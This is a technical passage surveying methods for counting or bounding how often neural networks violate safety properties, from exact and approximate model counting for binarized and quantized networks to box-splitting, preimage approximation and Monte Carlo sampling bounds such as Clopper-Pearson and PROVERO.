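The default tolerance is loose for comparing networks. Each true count can be up to 1.8 times smaller or larger than its estimate, so two estimates must differ by a factor of more than 1.8² = 3.24 for the guarantee alone to show which network has more violations. Even then, each estimate has up to a 20% chance of being off by more than a factor of 1.8.

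The actual errors seem to be much smaller. Baluta and colleagues counted three formulas repeatedly with values of ε from 0.1 to 0.8, and the estimates for the same formula never differed by more than about 11%. The strictest setting, ε = 0.1, took 16 times as long on average. At that setting, lowering δ from 0.2 to 0.01 also raised the running time, from about 3 hours to about 15 for two of the formulas and past the 24-hour limit for the third.

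### Turning a binarized network into a formula

A model counter takes a Boolean formula as input, so the network and the property have to be translated into one without changing the count. Baluta and colleagues built NPAQ (Neural Property Approximate Quantifier) to do this for binarized networks, whose nodes output only −1 or 1.

Each node adds up its inputs with weights of −1 or 1, adds a constant called the bias, rescales the result (a step called batch normalisation) and outputs 1 if the final number is at least zero. Take one node of the three-bit network f from the previous section. Its weights are all 1 and its bias is −2. With the rescaling constants that Baluta and colleagues give, the node outputs 1 when

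0.8 × (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2 + 0.37) + 2 ≥ 0

which simplifies to x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ −0.87. Here each input is −1 or 1. Replacing −1 with 0 turns the condition into x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1.065, and since a sum of bits is a whole number, this is the same as x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2. All the decimals have disappeared, and the node simply checks whether at least two of its three input bits are 1. Such a condition is called a cardinality constraint. A weight of −1 just flips the bit before it enters the sum. The whole network becomes a collection of these constraints, with one for each internal node and a few more for the output.

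NPAQ then writes each cardinality constraint as clauses using a sorting circuit. The circuit moves all the 1s to the front, so at least c of the bits are 1 exactly when the sorted bit in position c is 1. The smallest such circuit, a 2-comparator, sorts two bits. For example, the tampered network f₂ has a node that checks whether x₁ + x₃ ≥ 2. A 2-comparator sorts x₁ and x₃ into y₁ and y₂, and the formula requires y₂ to be 1.

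Only x₁ = x₃ = 1 meets this constraint, so the right count is 1. But the clauses say nothing about y₁ in this case, because the constraint depends only on y₂. The formula therefore has two satisfying assignments:

| x₁ | x₃ | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This encoding works for traditional verification because the formula has a solution exactly when the constraint does. But a counter that uses it would report 2 solutions instead of 1. A full network contains many of these helper variables, and the number left free may differ between inputs, so dividing by a fixed factor would not correct the total.

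The remedy is projected counting, which counts only over the input variables. The two rows of the table agree on x₁ and x₃, so they count as one solution. The bucket method then draws its parity constraints only over the input variables. Once the solver finds an input, the method excludes every solution with that input, whatever the values of the helper variables. The formula files on the tool's project page, *NPAQ*, list the variables to count over in a header line.

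Projection gives the right count if every genuine solution extends to at least one satisfying assignment of the encoded formula, and every satisfying assignment contains a genuine solution. Baluta and colleagues call this relation equi-witnessability. They prove that joining encodings with "and" preserves it, as long as the encodings share only the original variables. This lets NPAQ encode each node and the property separately and then combine the encodings.

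The formula must also exclude bit patterns that don't represent a valid input. In the census data that Baluta and colleagues use for their fairness counts, race has five categories and is encoded in three bits, so three of the eight possible patterns stand for no category. Without an extra constraint, NPAQ would count inputs that contain those patterns.

### How far NPAQ scales

Baluta and colleagues tested NPAQ on 84 binarized networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters and one to three internal layers. They checked robustness, trojan and fairness properties, which gave 1,056 formulas with up to about 3.5 million variables and 6.2 million clauses. NPAQ took at most a minute to write each formula and spent nearly all of its time counting. It solved 1,025 of the formulas (97.1%) within 24 hours each. Raising the limit from 12 to 24 hours added only 3.9 percentage points.

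The running time did not depend much on how many solutions a formula had, as expected, since the method lists the solutions in only one bucket. Network size mattered more, and 27 of the 31 formulas that NPAQ failed to solve came from the largest of the four network designs.

The success rate is less informative than it looks, because the formulas cover input sets of very different sizes. The robustness formulas involve at most about 75 million inputs. Even at 10,000 inputs a second, running the network on all of them would give an exact count in about two hours. Yet 26 of the 31 failures were robustness formulas. The trojan and fairness formulas are a better argument for the method, since they range over 2⁹⁶ and 2⁶⁶ inputs, and running the network on even the smaller set at the same speed would take more than 200 million years.

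NPAQ also gives every input the same weight. Baluta and colleagues mention weighted counting as a possible extension. Zhang, Ge and Ma describe a version in which each variable has a probability of being true, the weight of an assignment is the product of the probabilities of its values, and the counter adds up the weights of the solutions. This would handle the earlier example in which two input bits each equal 1 with probability 0.9, but it treats the variables as independent, which the pixels of a real image are not.

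### Exact counts from decision diagrams

Other tools aim for an exact count. One way is to convert the formula into a form that makes counting easy. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) does this for binarized networks. Like NPAQ, it first turns the network into cardinality constraints, but it then encodes them as binary decision diagrams.

A binary decision diagram is a flow chart that tests one bit at a time and ends in 0 or 1. Parts of the chart that would be identical appear only once. The three-bit network f outputs 1 when x₃ is 1 and at least one of x₁ and x₂ is 1, so its diagram needs only three tests:

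1. If x₃ is 0, the output is 0. Otherwise test x₁.
2. If x₁ is 1, the output is 1. Otherwise test x₂.
3. The output equals x₂.

One can count from the bottom of the diagram up. When x₃ = 1 and x₁ = 0, one of the two values of x₂ gives the output 1, and when x₃ = 1 and x₁ = 1, both values do. This gives a total of three inputs without writing out the full table of eight rows. Once the diagram is built, one can use it to answer many questions about the same network exactly, while NPAQ has to run its solver again for each one. However, a diagram can grow exponentially with the number of bits, and its size often depends heavily on the order of the tests.

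### Counting for quantized networks

Binarized networks are an extreme case of quantized networks, which store numbers with a limited number of bits to save memory and power. *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*, by Downing, Eiers and colleagues, presents VerQ2, a counting tool for networks with more than one bit per value. Their experiments use eight-bit numbers, which run from −8 to just under 8 in steps of 1/16.

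VerQ2 follows every path that a computation can take through the network. At each internal node, a result of zero or less becomes 0, a result above the largest value that eight bits can hold is capped at that value, and a result in between is rounded. VerQ2 writes each of these cases as a linear constraint on whole numbers and uses the solver Z3 to discard impossible combinations. For each complete path, it counts the violations that satisfy the path's constraints by using Z3 to find them one at a time, then adds the counts from all paths.

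Downing and colleagues compare two networks that detect Parkinson's disease from 22 measurements of a patient's voice. For one patient, they vary two measurements over 33 values each, which gives 1,089 inputs. Network A misclassifies 12 of these and network B 273, so their violation rates are 1.1% and 25.1%. These counts are exact, but only for those 1,089 inputs. On average over 11 such input sets, network A has the higher violation rate, at 9.6% versus 4.6% for network B.

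The main experiment used larger sets of several billion inputs each, in which 11 of the 22 measurements could vary. VerQ2 had 30 minutes for each of 160 tests and returned an exact count in 119. In 114 of those, the count was zero, which a traditional verifier could also have established. VerQ2 therefore returned an exact count in only 5 of the 46 tests with violations. In the other 41, it stopped early because time ran out or Z3 could not determine whether more violations existed. It then reported the number of violations found so far, which is a lower bound on the true count.

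Part of the reason is that VerQ2 lists violations one at a time, which takes longer when there are more of them. The approach works very well when violations are few. In one test, VerQ2 found that exactly 374 of almost 3 billion inputs break the property, or about one in 7.9 million. The tests with exact counts took about a minute on average, while Downing and colleagues estimate that trying every input would have taken around a day.

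| Tool | Networks | How it counts | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPAQ | Binarized | Lists one random bucket and scales up | Estimate with an (ε, δ) guarantee |
| BDD4BNN | Binarized | Builds a decision diagram | Exact count |
| VerQ2 | Quantized, eight bits in the tests | Follows every path and lists violations | Exact count, or a lower bound if the count is incomplete |

### Why a count for a binarized copy does not carry over

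Most networks use neither one-bit nor eight-bit numbers. Marzari and colleagues warn against binarizing such a network and reporting the copy's violation count as the original's, because binarizing a network generally doesn't preserve its violations.

A single node can show the problem. Suppose it has three inputs, each −1 or 1, and outputs 1 when 3x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is above zero. The weight on x₁ is larger than the other two combined, so the output depends on x₁ alone. Binarizing replaces the weight 3 with 1, so the binarized node outputs 1 whenever at least two of the three inputs are 1. The table shows how often each version violates two properties.

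| Property | Original | Binarized copy |
|---|---|---|
| If x₁ is 1, the output must be 1 | 0 of 4 inputs | 1 of 4 inputs |
| If at least two inputs are 1, the output must be 1 | 1 of 4 inputs | 0 of 4 inputs |

The copy has more violations of one property than the original and fewer of the other, so its count is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the original's count. Retraining the copy may bring its accuracy close to the original's, but the two networks can still fail on different inputs.

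None of this matters if the binarized or quantized network is the one in use, as is often the case in phones, embedded devices and medical implants. Analysing the full-precision version would then be a mistake. Downing and colleagues trained their networks at full precision, converted them to eight bits and counted on the converted networks, so their counts include the effects of rounding. For a network that runs at full precision, such as a standard ACAS Xu controller, counting requires a method that works on the original weights.

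## How can the violating share be bounded when inputs are continuous?

Tools for full-precision networks cut the input region into pieces, show that some pieces contain only safe inputs or only violations, and add up the sizes of those pieces. Some of the resulting bounds are certain and others hold only with high probability, often because the tools measure the pieces differently.

### Exact counting by splitting

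One can count violations by running a traditional verifier on smaller and smaller boxes. Marzari and colleagues' exact counter runs a verifier up to twice on each box, first to search for a violation and then, with the output condition reversed, to search for a safe input.

- If the box contains no violation, it adds nothing to the count.
- If the box contains no safe input, all of its points are violations and the counter adds them all.
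- If the box contains both, the counter halves it and repeats the checks on each half.

For their toy network, this gives the count reported earlier, 8,951 violations (87.7%) on a grid of 101 × 101 points. Three splits are enough to produce it:

1. Halve the square along the first input. If the right part contains only violations, it adds 51 × 101 = 5,151.
2. Halve the left part along the second input. If the upper piece contains only violations, it adds 50 × 51 = 2,550.
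3. Halve the remaining 50 × 50 points along the first input again. If one half is safe and the other contains only violations, this adds 1,250.

Such a run needs only 13 calls to the verifier because the border between safe inputs and violations follows the cuts. A slanted border crosses some boxes at every size, so the counter has to split those boxes down to single grid points. On a grid with 1,000 steps per input, a slanted line through a square crosses at least 1,000 cells. With five inputs, the border is a four-dimensional surface and can cross about 1,000⁴ cells, or a trillion.

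Marzari and colleagues' running times show this growth for networks with two hidden layers of 32 nodes each. The exact counter took between 196 and 234 minutes on networks with two inputs, but had not finished after 24 hours on those with five.

Trying every grid point would have been faster in the two-input case. Most of these experiments used three decimal places, which gives about a million points for two inputs. Marzari and colleagues later ran larger networks on a million random inputs in about half a second. With five inputs the grid has about 10¹⁵ points, which would take 16 years at that speed, so neither method is practical.

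The exact count also depends on a complete verifier. If the verifier can't confirm that some safe boxes are safe, the final count may be too high.

### CountingProVe: following one random branch

Marzari and colleagues built CountingProVe to avoid exploring every box. It follows a single random path through the splits, counts the violations in the small box at the end, and scales the result up. One run works as follows:

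1. Sample points from the current box and find those that are violations.
2. Cut the box at the median of these violations along one input, so that about half of them lie on each side.
3. Keep one side at random and discard the other.
4. Repeat until the box is small enough for the exact counter.
5. Multiply the exact count by 2ˢ, where s is the number of cuts, and then by a safety factor of 2^(−β), where β is a small positive number.

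Dividing the result by the number of points in the original region gives an estimate of the violation rate. A cut through an input range can't be relied on to divide the violations evenly, unlike the parity constraints used for Boolean formulas. Cutting at the sampled median makes an even division more likely, and the guarantee holds even when the division is uneven.

The guarantee follows from a short argument. Let C be the true number of violations. Each violation survives a cut with probability 1/2, wherever the cut lies, so it survives all s cuts with probability 2^(−s). The final box therefore contains C/2ˢ violations on average, and the average estimate is

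2^(−β) × 2ˢ × C/2ˢ = 2^(−β) × C

Markov's inequality limits how often a quantity that is never negative can be far above its average. Here it gives

Pr[estimate > C] ≤ (2^(−β) × C) / C = 2^(−β)

CountingProVe makes t independent runs and keeps the smallest estimate. That estimate is too high only if all t estimates are too high, which happens with probability at most 2^(−βt). It is therefore a correct lower bound with probability at least 1 − 2^(−βt).

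In the main experiments, β is 0.02 and t is 350. From the inequality alone, the probability that a single run exceeds the true count could be as high as 98.6%. The probability that all 350 runs exceed it is at most 2^(−7), or about 0.8%.

Uneven cuts weaken the bound, but it remains valid. Suppose there are 1,000 violations and one cut puts 900 on one side and 100 on the other. Ignoring the safety factor, the estimate is either 1,800 or 200. The average is still 1,000, but the smallest of many estimates will almost certainly be 200. Sampled medians matter because they help make the cuts more even. For one network with a true rate of 55.22%, increasing the sample from 500,000 to 5 million points narrowed the final interval from 13.8 percentage points to 2.2.

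The upper bound comes from counting safe points in the same way. If at least 40% of the inputs are safe, at most 60% are violations. Marzari and colleagues state that the resulting interval is correct with probability at least 1 − 2^(−βt), which is 99.2% here. Strictly, that guarantee applies to each end of the interval separately, so the probability that both ends are correct is at least 98.4%.

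The table shows the scaling test. The exact counter had a limit of 24 hours.

| Inputs | Exact rate | Time for exact count | CountingProVe interval | Time for interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.78% | 234 min | 19.70–22.60% | 42 min |
| 2 | 55.22% | 196 min | 54.13–57.50% | 34 min |
| 2 | 68.05% | 210 min | 66.21–69.10% | 45 min |
| 5 | No answer | 24 h | 8.42–13.20% | 122 min |
| 5 | No answer | 24 h | 48.59–52.22% | 124 min |
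| 5 | No answer | 24 h | 91.73–96.23% | 121 min |
| 10 | No answer | 24 h | 74.25–77.23% | 300 min |

The intervals are about 3 to 5 points wide, and all three that can be checked contain the exact rate. CountingProVe also took about four hours per network to produce the intervals for ACAS Xu discussed in the section on robustness.

A larger β and fewer runs shorten the computation but quickly widen the interval. With β = 1.5 and five runs, CountingProVe took 32 seconds for the network with a rate of 55.22%, but the interval ran from 19.39% to 84.35%. The factor of 2^(−1.5) reduces every estimate to about a third of its size.

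Even the small β of the main experiments limits what CountingProVe can show about rare violations. With perfectly even cuts, the lower bound on the violation rate is 98.6% of the true rate, and the lower bound on the safe share is 98.6% of the true share, so the interval for the violation rate is 1.4 percentage points wide whatever the true rate is. For five ACAS Xu networks that never violate property φ3, CountingProVe's upper bounds on the violation rate ranged from 2.3% to 2.9%.

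There seems to be little reason to prefer CountingProVe for the networks in this test. It draws 1.5 million points to place a single cut. Estimating the rate directly from a million random points, as described in the next section, would give a narrower interval at the same confidence in about a second.

### Certain bounds from sorted boxes

A tool can bound the violation rate without an exact count by sorting boxes of inputs into three groups: those it has proved safe, those it has proved to contain only violations, and those it can't yet decide. Suppose these groups hold 90%, 4% and 6% of the probability. The violation rate is then between 4% and 10%, because anywhere from none to all of the undecided share could be violations.

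The proofs use the same loose output ranges as traditional branch and bound, but check both ends of each range. If the output must be at least 0, a box is safe when the lowest value in its range is at least 0, and every input in the box violates the rule when the highest value is below 0.

Boetius and colleagues use this approach in their branch-and-bound method, which splits the input region into boxes and tightens both bounds as it goes. Li and colleagues do the same for inputs with Gaussian noise. They call a box whose probability they can compute easily a probabilistic hull. If an input has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the probability that it lies between a and b is

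½ × [erf((b − μ)/(√2 σ)) − erf((a − μ)/(√2 σ))]

where erf is the error function, which standard software can evaluate. For independent inputs, the probability of a box is the product of these values. With two inputs, for example, the box within one standard deviation of both means has a probability of 0.683² ≈ 46.6%. If the inputs are correlated, the method first rotates the axes to make them independent.

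Where to cut makes a large difference, since halving boxes blindly wastes effort on regions far from the border. The method of Li and colleagues looks for the border before cutting:

1. Take the undecided box with the highest probability.
2. Sample points in it, half from the Gaussian distribution and half uniformly.
3. If the sample contains both safe inputs and violations, draw more points and discard most of those whose outputs are far from breaking or meeting the rule.
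4. Fit a regression tree, a chain of simple cuts such as "is input 2 below 0.3?", that separates safe points from violations.
5. Use the tree's cuts to divide the box, and try to prove each piece safe or violating.
6. Stop when the undecided boxes hold less probability than a chosen limit.

The bounds are still certain because the samples only determine where to split the boxes. A bad sample can produce boxes that are hard to decide, but it can't cause an unsafe box to be counted as safe. Gaussian inputs are unbounded, so the search starts from a large box that contains, for example, 99.999% of the probability. The remaining probability stays in the gap between the lower and upper bounds. Li and colleagues report speedups of up to ten times over basic branch and bound on benchmarks including ACAS Xu and a rocket-landing controller.

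Every method that cuts the input region into boxes becomes slow as the number of inputs grows. Halving the range of each input once produces 32 boxes for an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, and 2⁷⁸⁴ for a 784-pixel greyscale image.

### PREMAP: proving part of a box safe

A box that crosses the border adds nothing to either bound, even if 99% of it is safe. PREMAP, a tool by Zhang and colleagues, can use the safe part. It approximates a preimage, the set of inputs that a network maps to a given set of outputs. If the chosen outputs are those that satisfy the property, the preimage consists of all the safe inputs.

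PREMAP computes a linear function of the inputs that the output never falls below, rather than one lowest output value for the whole box. The inputs for which this function is at least 0 are certainly safe, and they form a polytope, a region with flat sides. Zhang and colleagues call the collected polytopes an under-approximation because they lie entirely inside the preimage.

In their parking example, the network takes a car's position (x₁, x₂) and gives each lot a score. Both coordinates lie between 0 and 2, and the first lot covers the positions where both are at most 1. For the whole region, PREMAP finds that

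score 1 − score 2 ≥ −4.12x₁ + x₂ + 2.98

score 1 − score 3 ≥ 0.33x₁ − x₂ + 0.63

At (0.5, 0.5), the right-hand sides are 1.42 and about 0.3. Both are positive, so the network certainly ranks lot 1 above lots 2 and 3 there. At (0.5, 0.9), the second right-hand side is about −0.1, so that inequality is inconclusive, even though the position is in lot 1. A similar inequality covers lot 4. The positions where all three right-hand sides are positive form a polytope that the network certainly assigns to lot 1, and finding it requires no splitting.

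Linear functions that the output never exceeds give an over-approximation, a region that contains the whole preimage. Every input outside it is a violation, so the over-approximation gives a lower bound on the violation rate. The under-approximation gives an upper bound, which is needed to show that the rate is below a threshold.

PREMAP then improves the approximation by splitting. It picks the piece with the largest estimated improvement, splits it on an input or a ReLU, and computes new linear functions for both parts. Zhang and colleagues prove that the volume of the under-approximation never shrinks when PREMAP splits a piece, if it doesn't also adjust the linear functions by random sampling. A user can stop at any point and still have a valid set of safe inputs.

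Approximating the preimage is much faster than computing it exactly. An earlier exact method, which finds every region where the network is linear, took about 53 minutes on average for the parking network, which has only 20 hidden nodes. PREMAP covered about 94% of the preimage in 1.1 seconds, using four polytopes instead of 13. For a vertical collision-avoidance system whose networks have 21 hidden nodes each, the exact method took 106 minutes, while PREMAP covered 91% in 11 seconds.

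Zhang and colleagues also tested whether networks choose the right action on at least 90% of an input region. PREMAP confirmed this in 5.6 seconds for a collision-avoidance network and in 12.1 seconds for a controller that balances a pole on a cart. A lunar lander controller took 429 seconds. It has the same two hidden layers of 64 nodes as the pole controller, but eight inputs instead of four. PREMAP stops once it has confirmed 90% of the region, so the true violation rates may be far lower than 10%.

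Images require splitting on ReLUs. The test network classifies handwritten digits from 784 pixels and has six layers of 100 nodes. The goal was to cover 75% of the correctly classified inputs around one image. Reaching it took 29 seconds when every pixel could change by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 366 seconds when the limit was 0.09. When the pixels in a 4 × 4 patch at the centre could take any value, PREMAP covered only 43% after 514 seconds. With a larger 7 × 7 patch in a corner, it covered 86% in 6 seconds, probably because the corner pixels affect the output less.

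These bounds are loose because proving that 75% of a region is safe shows only that the violation rate is at most 25%, even if the network never fails in that region.

Another weak point is measuring the polytopes' volume. Every input in a polytope is certainly safe, but calculating the exact volume takes a lot of computation when the inputs have many dimensions. Zhang and colleagues measured coverage by sampling, and their threshold test uses an estimated volume, so the resulting bound on the violation rate is not certain.

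In one of PREMAP's image experiments, each pixel could change by up to 0.04. The verifier α,β-CROWN returned "unknown" after 267 seconds. PREMAP covered 100% of the region with two polytopes in 3 seconds, but only "up to sampling error". Full coverage would prove that no counterexample exists, but sampling can miss a small uncovered corner that contains one.

### BaB-prob: splitting on ReLUs

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) uses ReLU splitting to check whether a network satisfies a property with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%, when its input has Gaussian noise. Each branch of the search fixes some ReLUs as active or inactive. The method then computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that the input belongs to that branch and satisfies the property.

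Suppose the first bounds are 85% and 100%, which don't settle whether the share reaches a threshold of 95%. The method splits on one ReLU. The branch where it is active gets bounds of 60% and 63%, and the branch where it is inactive gets 34% and 36%. The lower bounds add up to 94% and the upper bounds to 99%, which is a tighter range but still includes 95%. The method next splits the branch with the wider gap and continues until the lower total reaches 95% or the upper total falls below it.

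This search always ends because a network has finitely many ReLUs. Once all of them are fixed, the network is linear on each branch and the two bounds are equal. With exact probabilities, the method gives an answer even when the true probability equals the threshold, where a method that splits on inputs may run forever.

Wang and Tsiotras compared their method, BaB-prob, with that of Boetius and colleagues on benchmarks from the 2025 verification competition. The table shows how often each method reached a verdict within 120 seconds. BaB-prob can use either of two rules to choose the next ReLU, and the table gives the better result.

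| Benchmark | Inputs | Boetius and colleagues | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92% | 48% |
| linearizenn | 4 | 100% | 95% |
| cersyve (control tasks) | 2–5 | 92% | 100% |
| safenlp | 30 | 42% | 99.8% |
| relusplitter (digit images) | 784 | 19% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 3,072 | 7% | 57% |

Splitting on inputs clearly works better for ACAS Xu, as does splitting on ReLUs for the benchmarks with 30 or more inputs. Zhang and colleagues say input splits work well in small problems because one cut through the input region can fix many ReLUs at once, while a ReLU split fixes only the chosen one. For the pole controller, PREMAP needed three polytopes with input splitting and 106 with ReLU splitting to reach similar coverage.

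BaB-prob also settles fewer queries on larger networks. On digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 256 nodes, it settled every query, in a quarter of a second on average. With ten layers of 1,024 nodes, it settled 57% of queries.

The bounds are certain in theory but only statistical in the experiments. A branch is a polytope, and its Gaussian probability has no simple formula like the one for a box, so Wang and Tsiotras estimated each probability from 100,000 random samples. They calculated a confidence above 99.99% for more than 99.5% of the verdicts.

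This removes much of the reason for the method, since one can sample the network directly, without branches. Wang and Tsiotras did so to check their verdicts on small test networks, treating the sampling tool's answers as correct. BaB-prob would have a clear advantage over sampling if it computed the branch probabilities exactly or bounded them with certainty.

Boxes are easy to measure, but it takes a huge number of them to follow a slanted border in many dimensions. Polytopes need far fewer pieces, though their volumes and probabilities are hard to compute.

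### ε-ProVe: judging boxes by their samples

The slow step in sorting boxes is usually proving that each one is safe. ε-ProVe, a tool by Marzari and colleagues for listing safe regions, replaces these proofs with random sampling. It runs the network on 3,500 random points in a box. If all of them are safe, it labels the whole box safe, and if all are violations, it labels the box unsafe. If the results are mixed, it splits the box. It stops after at most 18 successive splits and leaves any remaining mixed boxes off the list.

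Suppose more than 0.5% of a box consists of violations. The probability that 3,500 random points miss all of them is below

0.995³⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000002%

or about one in 42 million. Even with 10,000 boxes on the list, the probability that any of them is more than 0.5% violations stays below 0.1%. The guarantee is therefore that, with 99.9% confidence, every listed box is at least 99.5% safe.

This is much faster than proving boxes safe. For a two-input network on which the exact counter took 234 minutes, ε-ProVe listed 335 boxes in 0.4 seconds. They covered 78.5% of the region, where the true safe share is about 79%. For a robot navigation network with 22 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 nodes, it listed 545 boxes in about a minute. They covered 64.7% of the region, while 67.6% of a million sampled points were safe. The sampling took only 0.6 seconds, so the reason to use ε-ProVe is to locate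 the safe inputs.

Marzari and colleagues checked one list of 252 boxes with an exact counter. Of these, 250 contained no violations, and the other two had violation rates of 0.03% and 0.05%, far below the 0.5% that the guarantee allows.

ε-ProVe also guarantees that the list covers much of the safe area, but the guaranteed share falls quickly as the number of inputs grows. If the safe area consists of boxes whose sides are at least k times the smallest length ε-ProVe uses, the list covers at least ((k − 2)/k)ᵈ of it, where d is the number of inputs. For k = 10, this is 64% with two inputs but only 33% with five. The guarantee also requires the smallest boxes to be larger than 0.5% of the region at these settings. After 18 halvings, a box holds about 0.0004% of the region, so the guarantee doesn't appear to cover the experiments.

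ε-ProVe is fast but can miss rare violations. On the ACAS Xu network N3,3, it labelled the whole input region of property φ2 safe in 0.4 seconds, while the exact analysis mentioned earlier took almost seven hours. Marzari and colleagues confirmed with a traditional verifier that the label is correct. But a network that violated φ2 on one input in 10,000 would have a 70% chance of getting the same label, because that is the chance that 3,500 samples include no violations.

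## How much can random sampling establish?

The simplest way to estimate a violation rate is Monte Carlo estimation, which draws N inputs independently from the input distribution, runs the network on each one, counts the violations k, and reports k/N. ε-ProVe samples one box at a time, but sampling the whole input region at once is enough to estimate the rate. The method needs only the network's outputs, so it works for any architecture and even when the weights are secret.

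If the true rate is p, an estimate from N draws is typically off by about √(p(1 − p)/N). For the two-input network with a rate of 55.22%, a million draws give a typical error of 0.05 percentage points. The resulting interval would be about 0.24 points wide, compared with 3.4 points for CountingProVe's interval at the same confidence.

### From a count to an interval

The Clopper–Pearson interval turns k violations in N draws into a claim about the true rate. At 95% confidence, its upper end is the rate p at which k or fewer violations would occur with a probability of only 2.5%:

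Σ C(N, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)^(N − i) = 0.025, summed from i = 0 to k

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N draws. The lower end is the rate at which k or more violations would have a 2.5% probability. Software computes both ends from the beta distribution, as *AgentAssay* (2026) does for the rate at which AI agents pass a test. Three violations in 1,000 draws give an estimate of 0.3% and an interval from 0.06% to 0.87%.

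The interval is valid for every sample size and every true rate. It is usually slightly wider than necessary, because k must be a whole number and the probabilities rarely equal exactly 2.5%. The 95% describes the procedure rather than any single result. If many engineers each drew a fresh sample, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

When no draw violates the property, the upper bound has a simple form. A network with violation rate p passes N draws in a row with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

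p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. A hundred clean draws therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3%, and a million clean draws show that it is below three in a million. This rule puts the whole 5% error on the upper end. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval puts only half of it there, which gives 3.7/N.

It is easy to read too much into a sample with no violations. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network with a 1% violation rate, which shows no violations in 100 random draws 37% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below 1% takes 299 draws with no violations.

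### Additive and multiplicative error

Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on averages, gives the number of draws that keep the estimate within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ:

N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of one percentage point and 95% confidence, the formula gives 18,445 draws. It doesn't include the number of inputs, so the same number of draws is enough for an ACAS Xu network with five inputs and for an image classifier with 150,528. A larger network takes longer to run but doesn't need more draws.

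This guarantee is additive, and an error of one percentage point is useless for a rate of one in a million. An engineer would want an error that is small compared with the rate. The typical relative error of a Monte Carlo estimate is √((1 − p)/(pN)), so the number of draws needed for a given relative error grows in proportion to 1/p, as *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) also derives for failures in communication networks. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that estimating a rate of 10⁻ʳ with a relative error of 10% takes 10ʳ⁺² draws. The table applies this rule to a classifier that takes 0.003 seconds per input.

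| True rate | Draws for a 10% relative error | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 30 seconds |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 8 hours |
| 1 in a billion | 100 billion | 9.5 years |

Sampling can estimate the proportion of violations to within a fixed additive error with little computation, however many inputs a network has. This is consistent with the hardness result in the section on counting, which concerns multiplicative error. Unless NP = RP, no polynomial-time method can estimate the number of violations to within a constant factor on every network.

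Suppose someone translates a formula with 100 variables and exactly one solution into a network, so that the network has one violation among 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, a rate of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Random sampling would need around 10³⁰ draws to find that violation, so a sampler will almost certainly report a rate of zero. The additive error of that estimate is negligible, but zero is not within any constant factor of the true rate. A method that met the multiplicative standard on every network built from a formula in this way would have to solve the satisfiability problem.

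Random sampling is enough if the user sets a floor on the violation rates that matter. With a floor of one in a million, the user can estimate any rate above it to within about 10% from 100 million draws, and report anything smaller as "below the floor". The impossibility result does not apply here because it depends on rates that shrink exponentially as the network grows.

### Testing a threshold with PROVERO

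Checking whether a rate is below a threshold can take far fewer draws than estimating the rate, because when the rate is far from the threshold, it is easy to tell which side it is on. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) built PROVERO on this idea in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*. It takes the threshold θ, gap η and error probability δ described earlier, and assumes only that the draws are independent and that the network doesn't carry information from one input to the next.

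Their worked example uses θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01. With their bound, plain estimation takes 12 × ln(1/δ)/η² samples, or more than 55 million, whatever the true rate is. On a large image classifier that needs 0.07 seconds per input, this would take over 1,083 hours of GPU time.

PROVERO instead runs a series of small tests. Each one takes an interval from θ₁ to θ₂ and draws

N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² × ln(1/δ′)

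inputs, where δ′ is the error probability allowed for that test. It then compares the share of violations in the sample with a cut-off inside the interval. A share at or below the cut-off is evidence that the true rate is at most θ₂, and a share above it is evidence that the true rate is above θ₁. Wide intervals need few draws because the width is squared in the denominator, so PROVERO tries them first. If the true rate is 0.3, a typical run goes like this:

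1. Test the interval from 0 to 0.1 with 152 draws. Only a sample without violations would show that the rate is at most 0.1, and this one contains about 46.
2. Test the interval from 0.101 to 1 with 37 draws. A share above 35% would show that the rate exceeds 0.101. The sample share is probably near 30%, so the question stays open.
3. Halve the lower interval and test from 0.05 to 0.1 with 2,110 draws. The share is far above the cut-off of 7.3%, so this test can't show that the rate is below the threshold.
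4. Halve the upper interval and test from 0.101 to 0.55 with 96 draws. The cut-off is now 25.6%. The sample share exceeds it, and PROVERO answers "no".

This run uses about 2,400 draws, but an unlucky sample leads to narrower tests, which need more draws. Baluta and colleagues give 4,246 draws for this case, about 13,000 times fewer than plain estimation. At these settings PROVERO may run up to 19 tests, so it divides δ among them. The probability that at least one test gives a wrong answer is then at most δ, the sum of the individual error probabilities.

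The example overstates PROVERO's advantage, because the true rate of 0.3 is far from the threshold of 0.1 and the bound that gives 55 million draws is loose. Hoeffding's inequality would give about 10.6 million for the same accuracy. If the true rate is very close to the threshold, PROVERO ends up testing the interval from 0.1 to 0.101, which alone takes about 7.5 million draws.

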